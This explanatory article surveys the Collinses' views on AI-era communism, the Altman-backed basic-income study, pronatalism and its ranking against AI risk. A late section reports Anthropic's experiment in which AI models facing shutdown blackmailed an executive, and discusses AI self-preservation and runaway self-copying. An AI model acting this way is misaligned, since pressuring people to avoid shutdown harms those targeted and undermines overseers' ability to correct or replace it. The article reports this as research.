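The Collinses disagree about how ordinary people would live once machines did most of the work. In their 2026 debate on whether AI makes communism feasible, they agreed that communism can work in a family and in some Israeli kibbutzim, but that it has failed in every large country that tried it. Simone blamed much of this failure on a lack of information. She argued that Soviet planners never knew enough about what was scarce and where, and that AI could track supply and demand for planners. She also thought officials would have nothing to fight over in a community where people owned nothing.

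She expects governments to struggle under AI disruption and demographic collapse while the rich build their own high-tech societies. She thinks some of the rich will feel guilty about everyone else and have AI set up small communities that provide housing, food and something to do, perhaps a craft. She compared these communities to the old English country houses, which employed far more servants than they needed, and to nature reserves. The communities would appear only after the present systems had collapsed, because until then nobody would have the land or the right to govern it.

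Malcolm thinks communism fails because concentrated power attracts people who want to keep it. In his account of China's famine, local officials had to report a certain amount of grain to keep their jobs, so they claimed to have it, then handed over the villagers' food to meet the figure. Better information would not have helped, because the officials were the ones supplying it. He expects the same problem if a technology billionaire runs a territory. The people in charge of a failing programme would control what the billionaire heard, and the AI would flatter its owner. His present-day example is California, where he says large sums go to homeless people who live worse than homeless people elsewhere.

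Malcolm's argument is stronger, because Simone's plan depends on the continuing goodwill of people whom the residents can neither vote out nor bargain with. But his own solution has the same weakness. He would put the system in the hands of an austere caste with religious commitment, such as the Tibetan leadership under the Dalai Lama or "techno-puritans", followers of the Collinses' own new religion. Mao's officials were also ideologically committed, and Malcolm did not explain how a priesthood would keep out the ambitious people who, on his theory, take over everything else.

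### What people did with $1,000 a month

Malcolm's main evidence that free money goes badly was a study backed by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, Altman backed it because he believed people might need some form of basic income as AI replaces them in jobs. Malcolm said that people who received $1,000 a month for three years ended up with less money than people who received nothing. He said they also had no more children and spent no more time with the ones they had, and that relaxing was the only thing they did more of. Simone added that they had at least paid down some debt.

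The experiment gave the full amount to 1,000 randomly chosen low-income Americans aged 21 to 40. Another 2,000, the comparison group, received $50 a month.

Neither of them was quite right about money. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) concluded in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that the payments improved people's finances in the short term but perhaps not permanently. Recipients spent at least $300 more a month, mostly on housing, food and cars. Their savings and other assets rose slightly, but higher debts cancelled this out, leaving net worth almost unchanged. That is a disappointing return on $36,000, but it is not a loss.

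Malcolm was right about births. In *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children*, Krause, Rhodes and colleagues (2025) found that the transfers had no significant effect on the number of new children, and official birth records agreed with the survey answers. The money also didn't make people keener to have a baby soon. The results rule out an increase in births of more than about 15%, well short of the 25% that the Collinses say would stave off collapse.

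However, three years of payments may be a poor guide to a permanent income, because people who know that the money will stop have good reason not to plan a child around it. Other kinds of payment have had some effect. *The Effect of Financial Resources on Fertility* (2022), a study of lottery winners, estimated that a big win led to 6.6 more births per hundred households by the sixth year. Krause and colleagues also mention a scheme in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that raised pregnancy rates by paying $400 a month for nine months. Money probably helps a little, which is roughly what the Collinses say about government birth policy.

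His claim about time with children is partly right. FEE, a free-market advocacy group, quotes the researchers as saying that people used the hours they gained from working less for leisure, with no evidence of more time with children. OpenResearch's *Buying Back Time* is more positive, drawing on interviews with 117 parents, many of whom rearranged their days around their families. These interviews show what some parents did, but are weaker evidence about the average. Krause and colleagues found that because of the payments, recipients spent 12.6% more on their children, supervised them more closely and were somewhat less likely to hit them. Parenting improved only slightly overall, and the children did not consistently do better at school.

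Malcolm also accused the research team of lying about the results to suit Altman. The published papers give this little support. *Design for "The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers"*, by Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, includes a plan for analysing births and children, and the team later reported in the abstract of their paper that the money had not affected childbearing. Grants from two US government agencies helped pay for the analysis. OpenResearch does present the interviews more cheerfully than the papers present the numbers, which may be part of what annoyed him.

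He also said that Native American communities fall apart when they receive something like a basic income. Krause and colleagues describe research that found the opposite among the Eastern Band of Cherokee in North Carolina, who share the profits of a casino. Children in families that received the payments had fewer emotional and behavioural problems as teenagers and later did better in education.

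OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) has since proposed ways of giving families time as well as money. In their notes on it, Collins and Collins list trials of a four-day week at full pay, help with childcare costs, and a family benefit that would treat caring for relatives as economically valuable work. They credit OpenAI for the family benefit. But they object to its plan to move workers displaced by AI into paid childcare and eldercare, calling it "more atomization", presumably because strangers would do what families used to do. If the cash study is any guide, a shorter week would give parents more leisure and perhaps let them supervise their children slightly better, but would lead to few additional births.

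### A more religious future

At the end of the debate on communism, Malcolm said the society after demographic collapse would be one of "religious fanaticism, essentially". Simone agreed and said this had less to do with AI than with who would still want children after so much disruption.

Large families will plausibly be mostly religious, and AI could strengthen this pattern by removing any remaining economic reasons for having many children. But the children may not stay religious. The 2022 forecast depends on most of them doing so for several generations, through changes in work and daily life that no existing religious community has faced.

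In February 2026, Malcolm applied the forecast to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He argued that AI should align with this far more religious future population. Even if his forecast is right, it is hard to see how developers could act on the advice, because Orthodox Jews, the Amish and Quiverfull Christians all have large families but want very different things.

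## How do they rank population decline against AI risk?

In 2022, Simone and Malcolm Collins ranked AI alignment first, writing in a forum post that demographic collapse "will not matter" if people fail to solve alignment. Malcolm likewise called collapsing birth rates "probably a big deal (assuming we solve AI alignment)" in a note on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. His advice on what AI should align with also depends on somebody working out how to align it.

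A reader replied that this condition was too weak, because an AI that arrives soon and does what people intend will solve slow problems about as fast as a hostile AI would make them irrelevant. The reader concluded that long-term problems unrelated to AI are worth worrying about mainly if AI is delayed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought that AI able to automate many jobs was less than 20 years away. Another, who had spent hours on the Collinses' arguments, called the point "a real crux".

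### Three futures

| Case | What extra births would change |
|---|---|
| Misaligned AI soon | Almost nothing, if the AI kills everyone or takes control for good |
| Aligned AI soon | Little for the economy, but something for which cultures survive |
| AI delayed, or only partly useful | A good deal for pensions, city budgets and the supply of workers |

The first row covers the case where people don't survive badly behaved AI. If they survived the damage, the outcome would belong with the third case, because survivors would still need workers and taxpayers.

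An example with invented numbers illustrates how much the reply matters. Suppose a programme to raise birth rates would do 100 units of good in the third case, and the chance of misaligned AI soon is 20%. In the last column, births are assumed to do a quarter as much good under aligned AI, for cultural reasons.

| Chance that AI is delayed or only partly useful | Chance of aligned AI soon | Expected good if births matter only in the third case | Expected good if they matter a quarter as much under aligned AI |
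|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 60 | 65 |
| 30% | 50% | 30 | 42.5 |
| 10% | 70% | 10 | 27.5 |

Malcolm's own condition accounts for little of the loss, most of which comes from the possibility that AI works as intended. In the middle row, if alignment were certain to succeed and the misaligned 20% were split proportionally between the other two cases, the expected good would rise only from 30 to 37.5.

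The delay also has to be long. A child conceived now would count as a dependant until starting work in about 2047, so a baby boom would worsen the dependency ratio for its first 20 years. AI has advanced so quickly since 2022 that a delay of that length looks less likely than it did when the Collinses wrote their post.

### Who would be there to shape it

The Collinses' best answer is that even a good AI future depends on who is there to shape it, because AI that does what people intend will do different things for different people. On his forum profile, Malcolm Collins describes himself as "a long-time EA" and says he wants to preserve the kind of person who becomes an effective altruist, because the movement could die out through low birth rates. According to the 2022 post, this put a "ticking clock" on the movement's ability to solve the problems it cares about. StationLM reports that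 Simone said in the *Modern Wisdom* discussion that she wanted "space Koreans", along with Emiratis and Native Americans in space, and that these peoples are going extinct.

AI might be unable to revive a lost culture, because even a good record of it doesn't adequately replace people who live by it.

But timing weakens this answer too. Nearly everyone who will make decisions about AI in the next 20 years is already alive, and so are the effective altruists who might influence them. Few cultures would disappear in that time either. At the Collinses' figure of 0.89 children per woman, each generation of Parsis would be about 42% the size of the last, but there would probably still be tens of thousands of Parsis in 30 years. If aligned AI had arrived by then, a community that wanted to grow again would have far more help than it has today. The argument is stronger if AI takes several generations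 to arrive, or if the first people to control it permanently divide its benefits according to each group's size.

### Eleven generations

Population decline could still deserve attention if it were unusually easy to fix. The 2022 post called it potentially the most tractable cause that effective altruists work on, because it is not a tragedy of the commons, a problem in which each person gains from overusing something they share. One family can have more children whatever its neighbours do. The post gave the example of a family that would outnumber everyone alive today after eleven generations if each descendant had eight children.

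With 30 years between generations, the eleventh would be born about 300 years after the first. Over the first century, the family would produce four generations totaling 4,680 people. South Korea had more births than that in an average week of 2025. One forum user thought the plan was about as plausible as winning the lottery at least one Friday every year, and pointed out that only groups like Quiverfull have families that large. Another user thought the eleven generations were obviously a joke.

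Many large families at once would work faster. The 25% rise in fertility that the Collinses ask for would take South Korea from 0.8 to 1.0 children per woman. If everyone else carried on as before, about 3 women in every 100 would need to have eight children each. That is nearly 9,000 of the women born in each year, more than the "small handful of families" mentioned in the post. Reaching replacement level would take about 18 women in every 100 having eight children each.

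The post is also wrong to say that birth rates are not a commons problem. Parents pay most of the cost of raising a child, but the child's future taxes help fund everyone's pensions, including those of people who had no children. The Collinses themselves say each additional child now makes a family poorer. A couple deciding whether to have a third child therefore has little reason to consider the child's value to the rest of the country.

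Governments can try to make up the difference, but they end up paying for births that would have happened anyway. In a September 2025 discussion with Rodriguez, his co-host on *The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, Rob Wiblin said that to raise fertility from 1.5 to 1.6, a government pays for 16 children to get one extra. Wiblin, who said he was not really an expert, thought spending a couple of per cent of GDP could raise the rate by 0.2 or 0.3. Starting from 1.5, that would be an increase of 13% to 20%, which is more than the Collinses expect from government policy but less than their 25%. The post quoted a researcher, Reuben Abraham, who considered the problem totally unsolvable.

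### Their standing with effective altruists

Most effective altruists who responded publicly to the Collinses were unimpressed. The 2022 post had a score of −38 when one sympathetic commenter tried to explain the hostility. The commenter thought readers heard "we need more births" as a step towards forcing women to have children, and refused to believe the Collinses when they rejected that conclusion. Simone Collins's forum karma, which reflects other users' votes on what she writes, is −21.

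The couple's politics made things worse. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and effective altruism lost one of its largest sources of money. Simone texted a journalist that the couple's faction, which she described as more conservative and pronatalist, was now "100X more likely" to become a dominant one in the movement. A forum user posted the journalist's article as a warning about a possible power grab, and later said that nobody should have to debunk flat-earthers before warning about a flat-earth faction. Others answered that the forum should debate the Collinses' claims, and that one text message was weak evidence of a plot. One of them added months later that Simone's prediction had not come true.

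The Collinses did get money from a donor close to the movement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists $482,000 for Pronatalist.org from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives heavily to AI safety. The money went through a charity, the Pragmatist Foundation, and $50,000 of it was awarded before the round finished. The $482,000 was the sixth-largest of 28 grants and about 5% of the round's total. The Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety, got more than four times as much.

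The grant is weaker evidence of approval than its size suggests. Six people advised Tallinn, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund says its process favours projects that excite at least one adviser over projects that everyone likes. None of the six publicly objected to any grant in the round, but that doesn't mean most of them thought falling birth rates were as important as AI.

The Collinses later applied to the same fund for an AI project and were turned down. Malcolm said on *Based Camp* that when the fund asked about safety measures, he replied that he would use them only if he got the grant, because he wanted to release the project quickly. Simone joked that they did not live in the right group house in Berkeley, but Malcolm's answer seems enough to explain the rejection.

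By 2025, the couple were presenting pronatalism as a rival to effective altruism. That April, they released a *Based Camp* episode titled "Pronatalism's Triumph Over Effective Altruism", which compared the rapid growth of their movement with effective altruism and AI safety. The comparison has little bearing on how they rank population decline against AI risk, because a movement can grow quickly without its cause being the most important one.

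They still call themselves effective altruists, though. When the host of *Modern Wisdom* asked Simone in May 2026 why she cared about birth rates, the answer in StationLM's transcript was "we're hard effective altruists". The speaker added that people who care about humanity in a hundred or a thousand years will naturally care about demographic collapse, because it is a "civilizational level threat". A threat to civilisation is still less severe than the threat to human existence that many effective altruists fear from AI.

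### Why Malcolm expects people and AI to get along

Malcolm accepts that AI could be deadly but rejects the best-known argument that it will be. In a 2025 episode, he and Simone discussed an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, which put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email. The models learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut them down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's own model, used blackmail in 96% of trials, and leading models from four other companies did so in 79% to 95%.

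Malcolm thought the models did what a person would do to avoid being killed. He took this as evidence against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. By Malcolm's account, Yudkowsky expects AI to behave unpredictably and nothing like humans. Malcolm believes in "utility convergence", his term for the idea that as minds become more advanced, they come to behave alike and even to have similar internal structures. He also noted that models trained to write bad code start to behave immorally in other ways, which he found reassuring because it suggested that different kinds of good behaviour go together.

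The experiment also fits Yudkowsky's view. Almost any system with a goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal afterwards. In a version of the test that helps to separate the two explanations, the researchers told the models that their replacement would have the same goals but perform better. A model that cared only about its goals should have accepted this, yet Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 86% of trials. This result somewhat favours Malcolm's view, but the researchers also found that some models distrusted the promise and others barely considered the replacement. Since these models learned from human writing, their resemblance to people is weak evidence that every advanced mind would end up that way.

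Even human-like AI might not be safe, as people have often treated weaker groups terribly. Malcolm proposes an alliance called the covenant of the Sons of Man. Any person or AI could join by pledging to protect the autonomy of every intelligence descended from humanity, and members would act together against anyone who threatened it. An AI that copied itself without limit would break the pledge. Another episode with Malcolm also covered the risk of such AIs clogging up infrastructure. He argues that AIs would have good reason to join because a runaway AI would threaten them too, and he calls an alliance "our only path through this".

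Simone pointed out that Yudkowsky also expects a superintelligent AI to see other AIs as a threat and try to stop them. She thought he failed to follow the idea through. But AIs could police one another without including people, and people would have less to offer the alliance as AI improved. Malcolm would judge members by what they do, not what they say. That works only if an AI's behavior reveals the threat while the others can still stop it.

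The Collinses have not formally reversed their 2022 ranking. If Malcolm is right about the alliance, the first of the three cases is less likely, and pronatalist work is worth a little more. Their expectations about automation reduce its value by more than that. In 2026, they discussed on *Based Camp* what OpenAI's proposals would mean for a "post-labor world", in which Korea would no longer need more children to keep its economy going. They still campaign as hard as ever, and their concern for cultures explains that better than their concern for pensions does.

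### What other people made of the comparison

After hearing the Collinses on Clearer Thinking in May 2023, a forum user tried to work out where pronatalism should rank among causes. The user accepted that populations would fall across much of the world but doubted that economies would collapse, because AI would reduce the demand for workers. For this user, the remaining argument for pronatalism was the value of the additional lives themselves.

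The user's benchmark was a charity that distributes mosquito nets, which could save a life in Nigeria for about $3,100. If creating a life is as good as saving one, pronatalist work would have to produce an extra birth for the same price. Subsidies to American parents cost around $300,000 per extra birth, nearly a hundred times too much. Changing the car-seat rules that Simone complains about looked far better. By one estimate, the rules prevent about 8,000 births a year in the United States, so at $3,100 per birth, changing them would be worth about $25 million a year. A full calculation would also have to subtract the children whom car seats save in crashes.

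On this view, a birth is worth about as much under aligned AI as without it, since the child enjoys being alive either way. The user still put AI risk well ahead, because whether the world has 9 billion or 11 billion people in 2100 matters much less in the long run than whether humanity survives. The user also doubted that most people really consider creating a life as good as saving one. A regular *Based Camp* listener later objected on the forum that additional people would eat farmed animals, whose suffering might outweigh the good of those people's own lives.

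Wiblin disagrees with the Collinses more fundamentally. He told Luisa Rodriguez that a fertility rate of around 1 is "a population crash basically", but he doesn't worry about it at all. He expects AI to replace people in the coming decades, both as workers and in their influence over the world. If he is right about influence, having more children would not give a culture much say in how the future goes, so the Collinses' best answer would fail along with the economic one.

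Wiblin called his own view fairly unusual. He thought falling birth rates were still a very interesting question for people who expect AI to be "a bust". Others have reason to care too, because AI could transform office work and still leave South Korea short of electricians and nurses.
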